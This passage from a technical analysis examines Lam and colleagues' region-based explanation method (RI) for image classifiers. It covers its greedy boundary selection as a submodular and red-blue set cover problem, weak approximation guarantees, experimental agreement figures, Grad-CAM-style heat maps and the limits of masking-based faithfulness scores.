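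Lam and colleagues do not report τ(x), but their results show that it was above zero for some pictures. They treated each region as a classifier that gives every image inside it the class of x, and compared these classes with the network's. The two agreed on 99.85% of covered reference images for cats and dogs, 99.84% for food, 99.63% for a network that sorts faces into male and female, and 98.98% for retinal scans. If τ(x) had always been zero, they would have agreed on all of them. They disagreed on seven or eight of nearly 5,000 images for cats and dogs, and about 100 of 10,000 for the scans. The true number of disagreements may be somewhat higher, because an image inside several regions counted only towards the region with the largest coverage.

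The regions were nearly but not entirely pure, so the 2021 paper's claim that the network assigns every covered image to the class of x is not strictly true. The near-purity also depends on having enough boundaries. Lam and colleagues tried samples of 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 70 boundaries, and agreement with the network was clearly lower for the smallest samples.

The binary search suggested in the previous section might also bring τ(x) down to zero. RI would run it between x and each image of another class that the sample fails to separate from x, and add the boundary it finds to the sample. That boundary separates the pair, by the argument about straight lines above. This would take at most τ(x) extra boundaries, but they would be specific to x, so RI would have to repeat the search for every new image. A boundary chosen to exclude a single cat might also exclude many dogs, and it is unclear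 how much coverage the purer regions would lose.

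## Selecting boundaries with a greedy algorithm

RI cannot compare all 2^50 selections of its sampled boundaries, so it uses a greedy algorithm. Lam and colleagues justify this by proving that selecting boundaries is a submodular cost submodular cover (SCSC) problem, for which greedy algorithms already had performance guarantees. The proof is correct, but it guarantees much less about the selected regions than one might expect.

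### Why removed images have diminishing returns

A selection removes from the region every reference image that has a 0 in at least one of the selected columns of the table.

Let T be a selection, P a smaller selection inside T, and h a boundary outside T.

1. Adding h to P removes the images on the far side of h that P had left inside.
2. T removes every image that P removes, and perhaps others.
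3. If h removes an image that T had left inside, then P had left it inside too, so h also removes it when we add h to P.

So h removes at least as many new images when we add it to P as when we add it to T, which is the definition of submodularity. In the six-image table, h2 removes dog 4 and cat 6 if we select it first. If we select it after h1, it removes only cat 6, because h1 has already removed dog 4.

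The argument holds for any set of images we choose to count, such as all the reference images, only the dogs or only the cats. It is the usual argument for set cover, where one chooses sets and counts the elements in their union. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) uses this count as a standard example of a submodular function.

Crawford, Kuhnle and Thai (2019), in *Submodular Cost Submodular Cover with an Approximate Oracle*, define an SCSC problem by a cost, a benefit and a threshold. The cost and the benefit are both submodular and never fall as the selection grows. The task is to find the cheapest selection whose benefit reaches the threshold. RI's problem takes this form once we count the images removed instead of those kept:

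minimise |R| − |P ∩ R| over all P ⊆ Q, subject to |D(x)| − |P ∩ D(x)| ≥ |D(x)| − δ.

The cost is the number of reference images that P removes, the benefit is the number of other-class images that it removes, and the threshold is |D(x)| − δ. If x is a dog image, the pool contains 2,500 cat images and δ is 0, the selection must remove all the cat images and should remove as few dog images as possible.

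### The greedy rule

RI starts with no boundaries, so the region is the whole feature space. As long as more than δ other-class images are inside, it computes a ratio for each boundary it has not yet selected:

(reference images the boundary would newly remove) / (other-class images it would newly remove).

The greedy algorithm adds the boundary with the smallest ratio and repeats. With 50 boundaries, it takes at most 50 steps and computes at most 1,275 ratios. The selection is fast because each ratio only requires counting images in a table.

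The numerator of this ratio also counts the other-class images. If a boundary would newly remove s same-class and d other-class images, the ratio is (s + d)/d, or 1 + s/d. The 1 does not change how the candidates rank, so RI picks the boundary that removes the fewest same-class images per other-class image.

The rule for ties does not fit the published formula. Lam and colleagues write that if several boundaries have a numerator of zero, RI takes the one with the largest denominator. But every other-class image is also a reference image, so the published numerator is never smaller than the denominator. It can be zero only if the denominator is also zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. The tie rule makes sense if the numerator is s, because several boundaries may remove cats without losing any dogs, and starting with the one that removes the most cats is reasonable. The later graph version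 of the method counts only class members in its objective, which fits this reading. A working program also has to skip boundaries that would remove no other-class image, since their denominator is zero.

### An example with ten dogs and four cats

Suppose the reference images are ten dogs and four cats, x is a dog, and there are two boundaries. Boundary A removes cats 1 to 3 and one dog. Boundary B removes all four cats and two other dogs.

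| Step | Boundary | Cats newly removed | Dogs newly removed | Dogs lost per cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 2 | 2 |

RI takes A first because 1/3 is less than 1/2. (The published formula gives 4/3 and 3/2, so the choice is the same.) Cat 4 is still inside the region and only B removes it, so RI must also add B. The region then holds seven dogs, whereas B alone would have removed all four cats and kept eight dogs.

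Lam and colleagues' algorithm has no clean-up step, but a simple one would correct this mistake. After the greedy algorithm stops, a program could go through the selected boundaries and drop any that it can remove without letting an image from another class back in. Here it would drop A and recover the eighth dog. It would also shorten the explanation, because A would no longer be part of the "decision logic".

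Clean-up does not help when every selected boundary removes a cat that the others leave inside. Suppose there are 250 dogs, 25 cats and 50 boundaries, two for each cat. The first boundary for each cat removes that cat and nine dogs, and no two of these 25 boundaries remove the same dog. The second removes the cat and ten dogs, which are the same ten for every cat. RI compares nine dogs with ten and takes the first boundary. The comparison is the same for every other cat, so RI loses 225 dogs and keeps 25. The other 25 boundaries would have lost ten dogs in total and kept 240.

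This example is artificial, but overlap of this kind is probably common in RI, because boundaries sampled from similar images are likely to remove many of the same dogs. Once one of these boundaries is selected, each of the others removes fewer additional dogs. But RI evaluates only one addition at a time, so it may never select the first.

### How much worse than the best selection?

Guarantees for SCSC limit how many times the lowest possible cost an algorithm may pay. Wan, Du and colleagues (2010), in *Greedy approximations for minimum submodular cover with submodular cost*, start from a known result for costs that simply add up. In that case, a greedy algorithm pays at most H(α) times the lowest cost, where α is the largest benefit of any single item and

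H(α) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/α.

Wan and colleagues extend this result to submodular costs, and Crawford and colleagues report the new factor as ρ ln α. The natural logarithm ln α is slightly smaller than H(α), and ρ measures how much the costs overlap. For any selection of boundaries, we can add up the numbers of dogs that they remove individually and divide by the number they remove together. For RI, ρ is the largest value of this ratio over all selections. It is 1 if no two boundaries remove the same dog, and 25 in the example with 250 dogs.

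The greedy algorithm that Wan and colleagues analysed counts every dog a boundary removes against it, even dogs that earlier boundaries have already removed. RI counts only the newly removed dogs, which is more sensible. In the six-image table, once h1 is selected, h2 removes cat 6 without losing another dog, while h4 removes the same cat and loses dog 2. RI therefore ranks h2 above h4, whereas the other algorithm ranks them equally.

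Because of this difference, the guarantee does not automatically apply to RI, but a short argument proves a similar one. Suppose the best selection loses L dogs in total, and n of the N removable cats are still inside RI's region. Together, the boundaries in the best selection remove all n cats, and the numbers of dogs they remove individually add up to at most ρL. So at least one of these boundaries loses at most ρL/n new dogs per cat removed, and RI picks a boundary with a ratio at least as low. Adding up these losses as n falls from N to zero gives a total of at most ρL × H(N).

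### Why a limit on losses may say nothing about the images kept

For 2,500 removable cats, H(N) is about 8.4. Even if the boundaries don't overlap, and ρ is therefore 1, RI may lose up to 8.4 times as many dogs as the best selection.

| Dogs lost by the best selection | Dogs kept by the best selection | Most that RI can lose under the guarantee | Fewest that RI keeps under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
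| 10 | 2,490 | 84 | 2,416 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 840 | 1,660 |
| 200 | 2,300 | 1,680 | 820 |
| 300 | 2,200 | 2,500 (all of them) | 0 |

In the last row, the best region holds 88% of the dogs, but the guarantee allows RI to return a region with almost none. RI would still keep x itself, which lies on the right side of every boundary by definition. The guarantee limits the ratio of RI's losses to those of the best region, and eight times a small loss can be the whole class. The value of a summary, however, depends on what remains inside the region.

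The published cost also counts the removed cats, which makes this worse. A selection that removes all 2,500 cats and 100 dogs costs 2,600. Twice that is 5,200, more than the 5,000 images in the pool, so even a guarantee of at most twice the lowest cost would rule out no selection. In the retinal pool, three-quarters of the images belong to other classes, so even a factor of 4/3 would rule out nothing. Counting only same-class images leads to the same best selection and lets the guarantee rule out at least some others.

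One could also limit the number of dogs lost and remove as many cats as possible. A limit of 500 lost dogs would ensure that the region keeps at least 2,000. *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* (Iyer and Bilmes, 2013) shows that an algorithm for either version of the problem yields one for the other. But its method for this version is only guaranteed to remove about 63% as many cats as the best selection under a smaller limit. With 50 boundaries that overlap heavily, that smaller limit could be as low as ten dogs, so the region might still contain many cats.

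### Curvature, and a limit on every fast algorithm

Iyer and Bilmes also show how the difficulty of an SCSC problem depends on the curvature of its cost, which they write as κ. For each boundary, divide the number of dogs it newly removes after all the others by the number it removes alone. The curvature is 1 minus the smallest of these fractions:

κ = 1 − min over h of [c(Q) − c(Q without h)] / c({h}),

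where c counts the dogs that a selection removes. (Boundaries that remove no dogs cost nothing and are left out here.) If no two boundaries remove the same dog, κ is 0. If even one boundary removes only dogs that others also remove, κ is 1. The curvature is 0 for A and B in the example with ten dogs, and 1 in the six-image table, where h1 and h2 both remove dog 4. It is probably 1 or close to it in most of RI's problems, because among 50 boundaries a single complete overlap is enough.

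One of Iyer and Bilmes's methods first ignores the overlaps and counts every boundary at its full cost. It finds a selection with the ordinary greedy algorithm, corrects the costs around that selection, and repeats. Later rounds can only improve the result. For n boundaries, the selection's cost is at most n/(1 + (n − 1)(1 − κ)) times the lowest possible cost, multiplied by a logarithmic factor like H(α). Iyer and Bilmes also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor better than roughly √n/(1 + (√n − 1)(1 − κ)). The proof concerns large n, but putting n = 50 into both formulas gives an idea of the range.

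| Curvature κ | Factor that the method guarantees, before the logarithmic factor | Factor that no fast algorithm can always beat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 |

With full curvature and a logarithmic factor of 8.4, the guaranteed factor is about 420. Even if the best selection loses only six of the 2,500 dogs, the bound is then larger than the total number of dogs, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst-case bounds, and Iyer and Bilmes found that their algorithms did much better in experiments.

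The lower limit does not apply directly to RI. Iyer and Bilmes prove it by hiding one low-cost selection among a huge number of high-cost ones. An algorithm can look up the cost of any selection but has no other information, so it cannot find the low-cost one in a reasonable number of lookups. RI has the whole table, which shows exactly which images each boundary removes. This extra information does not necessarily make the problem easy, but there are results on that question for a more specific problem.

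### The same problem with red and blue elements

The red-blue set cover problem starts with a collection of sets whose elements are red or blue. The task is to choose sets that together contain every blue element and as few red ones as possible.

RI's problem has exactly this form when δ = τ(x). Each boundary is the set of images it removes. The removable other-class images are blue, and the same-class images are red. RI has to remove every removable other-class image, so the boundaries it selects must cover all the blue elements and should cover as few red ones as possible. The τ(x) images that no boundary removes belong to no set, so we can leave them out. A larger δ would give the partial version, in which only some of the blue elements need covering.

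*Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* (Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian, 2023) summarises known results on the problem's difficulty. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution within a certain factor of the best one, and that factor grows faster than any power of log m, where m is the number of sets. This holds even when every set has one blue and two red elements, or in RI's terms when every boundary removes one cat and two dogs. Under a further unproven conjecture, the factor cannot be much better than m^(1/4). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best guarantee had been roughly √m since 2007, and Chlamtáč and colleagues improved it to roughly m^(1/3).

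Some geometric versions of the problem are easier. For example, if the elements are points in the plane and the sets are unit squares, an algorithm can get as close to the best answer as one likes. But RI's feature space has so many dimensions that flat surfaces can divide the images in any way, so the geometry alone does not simplify the table.

The 2023 algorithm handles the kind of overlap that misleads RI. For each red element, it looks only at the sets that contain that element and solves a linear programme to find a group of them that covers many blue elements but few red ones. It adds the group to the selection and repeats until it has covered all the blue elements. In the example with 250 dogs, trying one of the ten shared dogs leads directly to the 25 boundaries that remove it.

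But this algorithm's guarantee is useless for a sample as small as RI's. With 50 boundaries, m^(1/3) is 3.7, but the logarithmic factors for 2,500 dogs and 2,500 cats raise the guaranteed factor to about 1,050. A much simpler method guarantees a factor of 50. For each cat, it picks the boundary that loses the fewest dogs among those that remove the cat. The best selection must also remove that cat, so it loses at least as many dogs as this one boundary. The method picks at most 50 boundaries, so together they lose at most 50 times as many dogs as the best selection.

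Because the sample is small, the problem has only 50 yes-or-no decisions, and a standard integer-programming solver might well find the best selection. Even if the solver ran out of time, it would give a lower bound on the number of dogs that any selection must lose, and one could compare RI's loss with that bound. Lam and colleagues do not compare their greedy selections with the best ones, so nobody knows how many images RI loses by selecting greedily.

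Red-blue set cover is also a way of learning rules. An image lies outside the selected region if h1 removes it, or h2 removes it, and so on. RI therefore searches for a rule made of "or"s that is true of every removable cat and as few dogs as possible. Chlamtáč and colleagues mention a variant that allows errors on both sides, so it could leave a cat inside if removing it would also remove too many dogs. In the example with ten dogs, it might stop after A, with nine dogs and one cat inside, whereas RI goes on to remove the last cat and two more dogs with it.

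### Recent work on related problems

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend submodular cover in ways that do not quite fit RI. *Covering a Few Submodular Constraints and Applications* (2025) handles several requirements at once. This might suit the retinal network, where each of the three other classes could have its own requirement. The algorithm's expected cost is barely above the lowest possible, but it is guaranteed to meet only about 63% of each requirement. If the requirement were to remove 2,500 images, about 920 could stay inside. The paper also assumes that every item has a fixed cost and that these costs add up, which is not true for RI when two boundaries remove the same dog.

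Other papers restrict which items can be selected together. *Bicriteria Algorithms for Submodular Cover with Partition and Fairness Constraints* (2026) limits how much of the selection may come from each group of items. *k-Submodular Cover Problem with a Matroid Constraint* (2026) allows several kinds of choice for each item, again with additive costs. Neither improves the guarantee for RI's overlapping costs.

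Additive costs would suit the aim of explaining a region with as few boundaries as possible. *Bicriteria Approximation Algorithms for the Submodular Cover Problem* (Chen and Crawford, 2023) describes a greedy algorithm that meets 99% of a requirement with at most about 4.6 times the smallest possible number of items. If the requirement were to exclude 2,500 cats from a region, up to 25 might remain inside. RI does not limit the number of boundaries, and Lam and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 boundaries its regions typically use.

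### How the regions performed on four networks

Since the guarantees are so weak, the case for the greedy algorithm depends on measurements. Lam and colleagues trained four VGG-19 networks, each starting from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Task | Training images | Test images | Reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 25,000 | 12,500 | 5,000 |
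| Male and female faces | 47,009 | 11,649 | 5,000 |
| Retinal scans, normal or one of three diseases | 108,309 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Food and other photographs | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The reference images came from the training data. For each task, Lam and colleagues also drew 1,000 images from the test data, which RI did not use to build its regions.

They chose which images to explain by clustering the reference images with k-means, which groups points around a set of centres in feature space. They used ten clusters per class and ran RI on the image nearest to each centre, which gave 40 regions for the retinal scans and 20 for each of the other tasks. This step is separate from RI and spreads out the inputs, which helps the regions cover the pool.

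They then used the regions as a classifier, as described in the previous section, and compared its predictions with both the true labels and the network's predictions. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs.

| Task | Images | Inside at least one region | Same class as the network | Same class as the true label | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | Reference | 99.83 | 99.85 | 99.85 | 100.00 |
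| | Unseen | 99.84 | 99.28 | 98.38 | 98.80 |
| Faces | Reference | 97.95 | 99.63 | 96.25 | 95.34 |
| | Unseen | 98.18 | 98.98 | 94.95 | 94.00 |
| Retinal scans | Reference | 99.69 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 99.58 |
| | Unseen | 99.88 | 98.44 | 98.14 | 97.50 |
| Food | Reference | 99.45 | 99.84 | 99.84 | 100.00 |
| | Unseen | 99.68 | 98.54 | 97.87 | 98.50 |

The comparison with the network on unseen images is the most informative. RI chose its boundaries to remove other-class reference images, so the good agreement on reference images is partly a result of that choice. The unseen images played no part in it, yet the regions still agreed with the network on at least 98.4% of the ones they covered. This is good evidence that the regions generalise, even though some of their boundaries may be spurious. Disagreement did rise between the reference and unseen images, from 0.15% to 0.72% for cats and dogs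 and from 0.16% to 1.46% for food, which had the smallest reference pool.

The figures do not show how much of this success is due to RI's boundaries. A network that correctly classifies 98.8% of unseen cats and dogs has probably separated the two classes well by its last convolutional layer. A much simpler classifier, such as one that gives each image the class of the nearest cluster centre, might then agree with the network almost as often as RI does. Lam and colleagues do not report such a comparison, and write that the explanation methods they compared with RI cannot serve as classifiers. This is true of heat maps but not of the clusters.

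Coverage is above 97% in every row, and agreement is also high, so the regions did not reach this coverage by including many images of other classes. But this is the combined coverage of 20 or 40 regions, and it would be about the same whether each region held nearly all of its class or only a tenth of it. Lam and colleagues define the representativeness of an explanation as the number of images in a single region, which is not in the table. In another experiment they ranked up to 1,000 images for each input, which suggests that single regions were often large. High combined coverage also does not mean that the greedy algorithm did well on each picture, because one region may cover the dogs that another leaves out.

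### Where the regions and the network's mistakes part

For faces and unseen retinal scans, the regions matched the true labels more often than the network did. Lam and colleagues explain that they scored the regions only on images the regions covered but scored the network on all images, and that the uncovered ones may contain more of the network's mistakes.

The figures for faces support this explanation. The network misclassified about 233 of the 5,000 reference faces, and the regions left about 102 faces uncovered. On the covered faces, the regions made about 184 mistakes and disagreed with the network about 18 times, so the network made between 166 and 202 mistakes there. Its other 31 to 67 mistakes must have been on the uncovered faces. The network was therefore wrong on roughly 30% to 66% of the uncovered faces, compared with less than 5% of all the reference faces.

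That explanation does not fully account for the results on the unseen retinal scans. The regions covered about 999 of the 1,000 scans and labelled about 980 of them correctly, while the network was right on 975 of the 1,000. The regions therefore corrected more mistakes than they introduced. A likely reason is that some misclassified scans lie among scans of their true class in feature space. The network's boundary bends around these scans, but the few flat surfaces that RI selects leave them grouped with their true class.

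The regions are supposed to describe the network, so a higher score against the true labels is not necessarily an advantage. If the regions leave out many of the network's mistakes and correct others, someone who relies on them will think the network is better than it is. Agreement of 98% or 99% can hide this, because a good network makes few mistakes. On the retinal scans, the regions disagreed with the network about 16 times and the network made 25 mistakes. Lam and colleagues do not separately report how often the regions agree with the network on the images it gets wrong, which would be more useful to know.

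### How many boundaries are enough

In the tests with 1 to 70 boundaries, agreement with the true labels and agreement with the network were both low for the smallest samples, rose as Lam and colleagues added boundaries, and levelled off by about 50. Their statement that the number of boundaries has little influence is therefore true only of large samples.

They attribute the poor results of small samples to a lack of descriptive power, since a few flat surfaces cannot follow a complicated boundary. The tolerance τ(x) also contributes, because a small sample leaves more cats inside the region, where the region classifier labels them as dogs.

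A larger sample gives RI more boundaries to choose from, which helps it keep dogs. But it also makes more cats removable, and RI must remove them no matter how many dogs are lost with them. Lam and colleagues plot only the two kinds of agreement against sample size, so it is unclear whether individual regions grow or shrink as the sample gets larger. At least with 50 boundaries, 20 or 40 regions together still covered nearly every image.

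## Turning a selected region into example images and heat maps

RI stores a selected region as a set of flat boundaries, each with thousands of coefficients that people can't interpret directly. It therefore shows the covered images most similar to the image under study, x, with a heat map on each. It chooses these images and computes the heat maps using the coefficients W of the selected boundaries and the images' feature maps.

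### Drawing boundaries as a heat map

Each grid in a feature map is called a channel, and W has one entry for every position in every channel. Lam and colleagues turn W into a heat map using a method similar to Grad-CAM, which weights the channels by the gradient of a class score.

1. If ⟨W, ψ(x)⟩ + b is negative, RI reverses the signs of W and b, so that W points towards x's side of the boundary.
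2. It averages the entries of W over all positions in a channel, which gives one weight per channel.
3. At each position, it multiplies the channel values by their weights and adds them up.
4. It replaces negative totals with zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and rescales the values.
5. It does this for every selected boundary and averages the maps.

For any other covered image, RI keeps the channel weights and applies them to that image's own feature map.

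Here is an example with two channels and two positions, left and right. The boundary has b = −1.

| | Channel 1, left | Channel 1, right | Channel 2, left | Channel 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Feature map of x | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature map of another covered image | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The channel weights are 2 and −1. For x, the total is 2·1 − 1·1 = 1 on the left and 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 on the right, so the right half is brighter. For the other image, the totals are 3 and −1, so only the left half is highlighted.

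RI sets negative totals to zero and rescales each map before averaging, so one boundary cannot cancel the evidence of another, and a boundary with small totals counts as much as one with large totals. Suppose a second boundary has channel weights −1 and 2. Its totals for x are 1 on the left and −1 on the right. If we scale each map so that its largest value is 1, the first map becomes 0.2 and 1, the second becomes 1 and 0, and their average is 0.6 and 0.5. The left half is now slightly brighter. Averaging the raw totals would have given 1 and 2, with the right half twice as bright.

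The finished map shows why an image lies inside the region, which may differ from why the network chose the image's class. In the retinal network, RI may sample a boundary from a scan whose two leading classes are both diseases. That boundary can still help enclose a normal scan. The boundary's heat map on the normal scan then shows features that distinguish one disease from the other.

### Highlighting what the boundary ignores

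In the example, every entry of W for the right half is zero, so nothing in that half can affect which side x lies on. Yet the first boundary's map is brightest there, because averaging spreads each channel's weight over all positions.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that this happens in realistic networks. They trained a VGG-like network on ImageNet with the weights connecting its head to the lower nine of the feature map's 14 rows fixed at zero, so the bottom 24% of the picture could not affect the prediction. The right class was still among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% without this restriction.

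They then made 100 composite photographs, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the invisible strip. For each heat map, they took the square root of the sum of squared values inside the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole picture. This ratio averaged 22.7% for Grad-CAM, 28.8% for Grad-CAM++, which weights the gradients differently, and 19.9% for Score-CAM, which sets the weights by masking the picture and recording the network's output. It was zero for HiResCAM, which multiplies the gradient and the feature map position by position instead of averaging the gradient within each channel.

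Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test RI, but its formula leads to the same problem. In their network, every W would be zero in the lower nine rows, but RI would still highlight an animal there if the animal activated channels with large positive weights.

RI could adopt the position-by-position product. For x in the example, this gives 2 on the left and 0 on the right, which add up to ⟨W, ψ(x)⟩ = 2. Adding b gives 1, and the positive sign shows which side of the boundary x is on. For the other image, the products are 6 and 0. Because the boundary is the same flat surface everywhere in feature space, such a map would account exactly for which side any covered image is on. A drawback is that each position in the feature map depends on a large patch of pixels. For this reason, HiResCAM left 61% of the picture blank in the restricted network, although only 24% was invisible.

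### Ranking the covered images

To decide which covered images to show first, RI computes the distance

Dist(x, x′) = Σ |⟨W, ψ(x)⟩ − ⟨W, ψ(x′)⟩|,

where the sum runs over the selected boundaries. W is the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to the surface. Two images are therefore close if they have similar positions relative to every selected boundary, even if they differ in other ways.

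This example uses the small head from the section on sampling, with x at (1, 1). The selected boundaries are the head's two real ones, t1 − 2·t2 + 5 = 0 with normal (1, −2), and 5 − 2·t2 = 0 with normal (0, −2). The region also contains image E at (4, 1) and image F at (1, 2).

| Image | Euclidean distance from x | Difference for the first normal | Difference for the second normal | RI's distance |
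|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

F is closer to x in a straight line, but RI ranks E first. E differs from x only in t1, which does not affect the second boundary, whereas F is closer than x to both boundaries.

A redundant boundary can reverse this order. Suppose RI has also selected the spurious surface t1 = −1, with normal (1, 0), although the other two surfaces already exclude every cat. The region still covers the same reference images, but E's distance rises to 6 while F's stays at 4, so F comes first. The greedy algorithm can leave such boundaries in the selection, and the clean-up step in the previous section would remove them.

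The length of a normal also affects the ranking. Multiplying the equation t1 − 2·t2 + 5 = 0 by 3 leaves the surface unchanged but makes its normal (3, −6). With the original two boundaries, E's distance becomes 9 and F's becomes 8, so F again comes first. In RI, a normal is long if the gap between the two leading scores changes quickly at the sampled image, so a few steep boundaries could decide the ranking. Lam and colleagues do not mention scaling the normals to equal length. With that scaling, the order would not depend on how the equations are written, and E would come first, with a distance of 1.34 against F's 1.89.

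The images at the top of the list are those nearest x, so they may not be typical of the region. If x is an unusual dog, the list will start with dogs that are unusual in the same way. The top images also don't show where the region ends. In the example, F is only 0.5 from the edge, while x and E are both 1.5 away, but RI shows E first. A program could find a typical image by choosing the one with the smallest total distance to all the others, and borderline images by measuring each image's distance to the nearest selected boundary. Borderline images would help someone who wants to know how far an explanation extends.

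Lam and colleagues compare the two rankings for a picture of a woman. The four images RI ranked as most similar were all of adult women, while the fourth by Euclidean distance was of a baby. RI's heat maps highlighted eyes and eyebrows in all five pictures. This single example does not show how often RI's ranking is better.

### Scoring a heat map by blacking out pixels

The 2021 paper evaluates heat maps with two scores, which *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) credits to the designers of Grad-CAM++. Lam and colleagues keep the 20% of pixels that a map ranks highest, make the rest black, and run the network again. If Y is the original score for the class and Y′ is the score after masking, then

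average drop = the mean of max(0, Y − Y′)/Y, and

average increase = the share of images for which Y′ is larger than Y.

Suppose one picture's score falls from 0.98 to 0.49 and another's rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The drops are 50% and 0%, so the average drop is 25%. The average increase is 50%, because one of the two scores rose. A good map should have a low average drop and a high average increase.

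The original version of these scores multiplies the picture by the heat map instead of keeping a fixed share of the pixels. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed that a useless map can easily get the best scores this way. Their "Fake-CAM" is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, so it leaves the picture almost unchanged. For a VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, it had an average drop of 0.15% and an average increase of 45.51%, compared with 26.13% and 24.75% for Score-CAM, the best real method in that test.

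Keeping exactly 20% of the pixels closes this loophole, because every map then leaves out the same amount. Both scores remain in use. *JAFAR* (2025), which proposes a way to enlarge feature maps, reports them alongside newer scores that penalise maps for covering too much of the picture or for changing when the picture is masked.

### RI against Grad-CAM, its variants and ACE

Lam and colleagues compared RI with the three Grad-CAM methods and with ACE, which explains a class by grouping similar patches from its images. They built one explanation for each of the 20 or 40 clusters described in the previous section and reused these explanations on the unseen images. Each cell gives the average drop, then the average increase, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

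| Task | RI | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2.00 / 30.72 | 2.30 / 32.90 | 3.07 / 29.12 | 3.72 / 28.10 | 36.27 / 1.36 |
| Faces | 12.70 / 6.12 | 23.01 / 4.40 | 29.53 / 3.46 | 23.88 / 3.30 | 46.37 / 2.26 |
| Retinal scans | 12.57 / 27.54 | 35.34 / 22.02 | 21.04 / 23.24 | 14.12 / 25.60 | 65.36 / 4.44 |
| Food | 8.08 / 26.66 | 9.22 / 23.34 | 9.04 / 22.14 | 10.44 / 19.56 | 39.88 / 24.80 |

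RI has the lowest average drop in all four rows and the highest average increase in all but cats and dogs, where Grad-CAM's is higher. RI is far ahead of every other method only for faces. On the retinal scans it does much better than Grad-CAM, but its lead over Score-CAM is 1.55 points, and Score-CAM's results had a standard deviation of 1.39 across runs. For cats and dogs, the difference between RI and Grad-CAM is larger than the variation between runs but too small to matter to someone looking at the maps.

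The comparison depends on how Lam and colleagues adapted the other methods. Grad-CAM normally computes new channel weights for each picture. Lam and colleagues instead computed the weights once per cluster, from the picture nearest its centre, and applied them to every unseen picture assigned to that cluster. For ACE, they cut each unseen picture into patches and matched the patches to the concepts ACE had found in the cluster. ACE could keep slightly more than 20% of the pixels because it adds whole patches until it passes that threshold.

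Lam and colleagues call this fair because RI also reuses its weights, and it is fair as a test of which method's weights transfer best to similar images. But Grad-CAM can compute new weights for a new picture in one backward pass, so there is no reason to reuse old ones. The table therefore does not show that RI explains a new picture better than Grad-CAM in normal use. When Lam and colleagues scored the methods only on the pictures for which they had computed the explanations, Score-CAM had a slightly lower average drop than RI on three of the four tasks.

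It is also hard to tell which part of RI produced its lead, because it differs from the adapted Grad-CAM in several ways:

- RI averages the maps of several boundaries, while Grad-CAM uses the gradient from one picture. Averaging Grad-CAM's weights over a whole cluster might help it just as much.
- RI's W is the gradient of the gap between two class scores. Features that raise both scores equally cancel out, which could matter a lot for faces, where both classes share most of their features. One could apply Grad-CAM to the same gap.
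- RI assigns an unseen picture to a region that contains it, and falls back on the nearest cluster centre only if there is none. The other methods always use the nearest centre, which may belong to a different class. Their weights would then describe the wrong class.

Lam and colleagues do not report tests that separate these effects. The first two would suggest a simple improvement to Grad-CAM, and only the third would be evidence for the selected regions.

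In a second experiment, Lam and colleagues built 1,000 explanations and scored each on up to 1,000 similar reference images. RI again had the lowest average drop on every task. But each method was scored on the images that its own distance ranked as most similar, so RI and the other methods were tested on different images. The researchers explain RI's poor average increase in the food task by noting that many of its similar images already had scores close to 100%. Those high scores could also make RI's average drop look better, if the network's predictions for such images are harder to change.

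A search of preprint titles found no independent replication of RI, although a broader comparison could include one. Lam and colleagues published a notebook with their code, so the missing comparisons should not be difficult to run.

### Why black pixels are a problem

A picture that is 80% black is unlike anything in the training data, so if the score falls, the cause may be the loss of important evidence or the black area itself. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) treats this as a basic weakness of masking scores and adds that different scores often rank the same methods differently.

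This alone does not explain RI's average drop of 2% on cats and dogs. If the network ignored the remaining pixels and gave every masked picture the same scores, the average drop would be about 50% on equal numbers of confidently classified cats and dogs, because one class would lose whatever the other gained. The 2% therefore shows that the pixels RI keeps are enough to tell the two animals apart. But the table has no row for a random or central patch of the same size. Pets are often in the middle of a photograph, so a central square might do nearly as well.

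Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much such a baseline can matter. They tested seven heat-map methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of importance and recorded the network's confidence after every 5% of the patches. A smaller area under the resulting curve means the map found patches the network relied on. They filled the removed patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or left them out of the transformer's computation.

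| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When removed patches were replaced with black, choosing them by heat map gave nearly the same result as choosing them at random. When the transformer skipped the patches instead, Grad-CAM was clearly better than random. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in all four columns, even though it never highlighted the invisible strip in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, so a method can do well on one test of faithfulness and poorly on another.

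These results may not carry over fully to RI. The MRI classifier labelled only 57% of its 116 test scans correctly, and its "black" was far below any value in the scans, whereas an ordinary photograph may contain black pixels. Still, Lam and colleagues used only one fill colour, so it is unknown whether the methods in their table would rank in the same order with a different colour.

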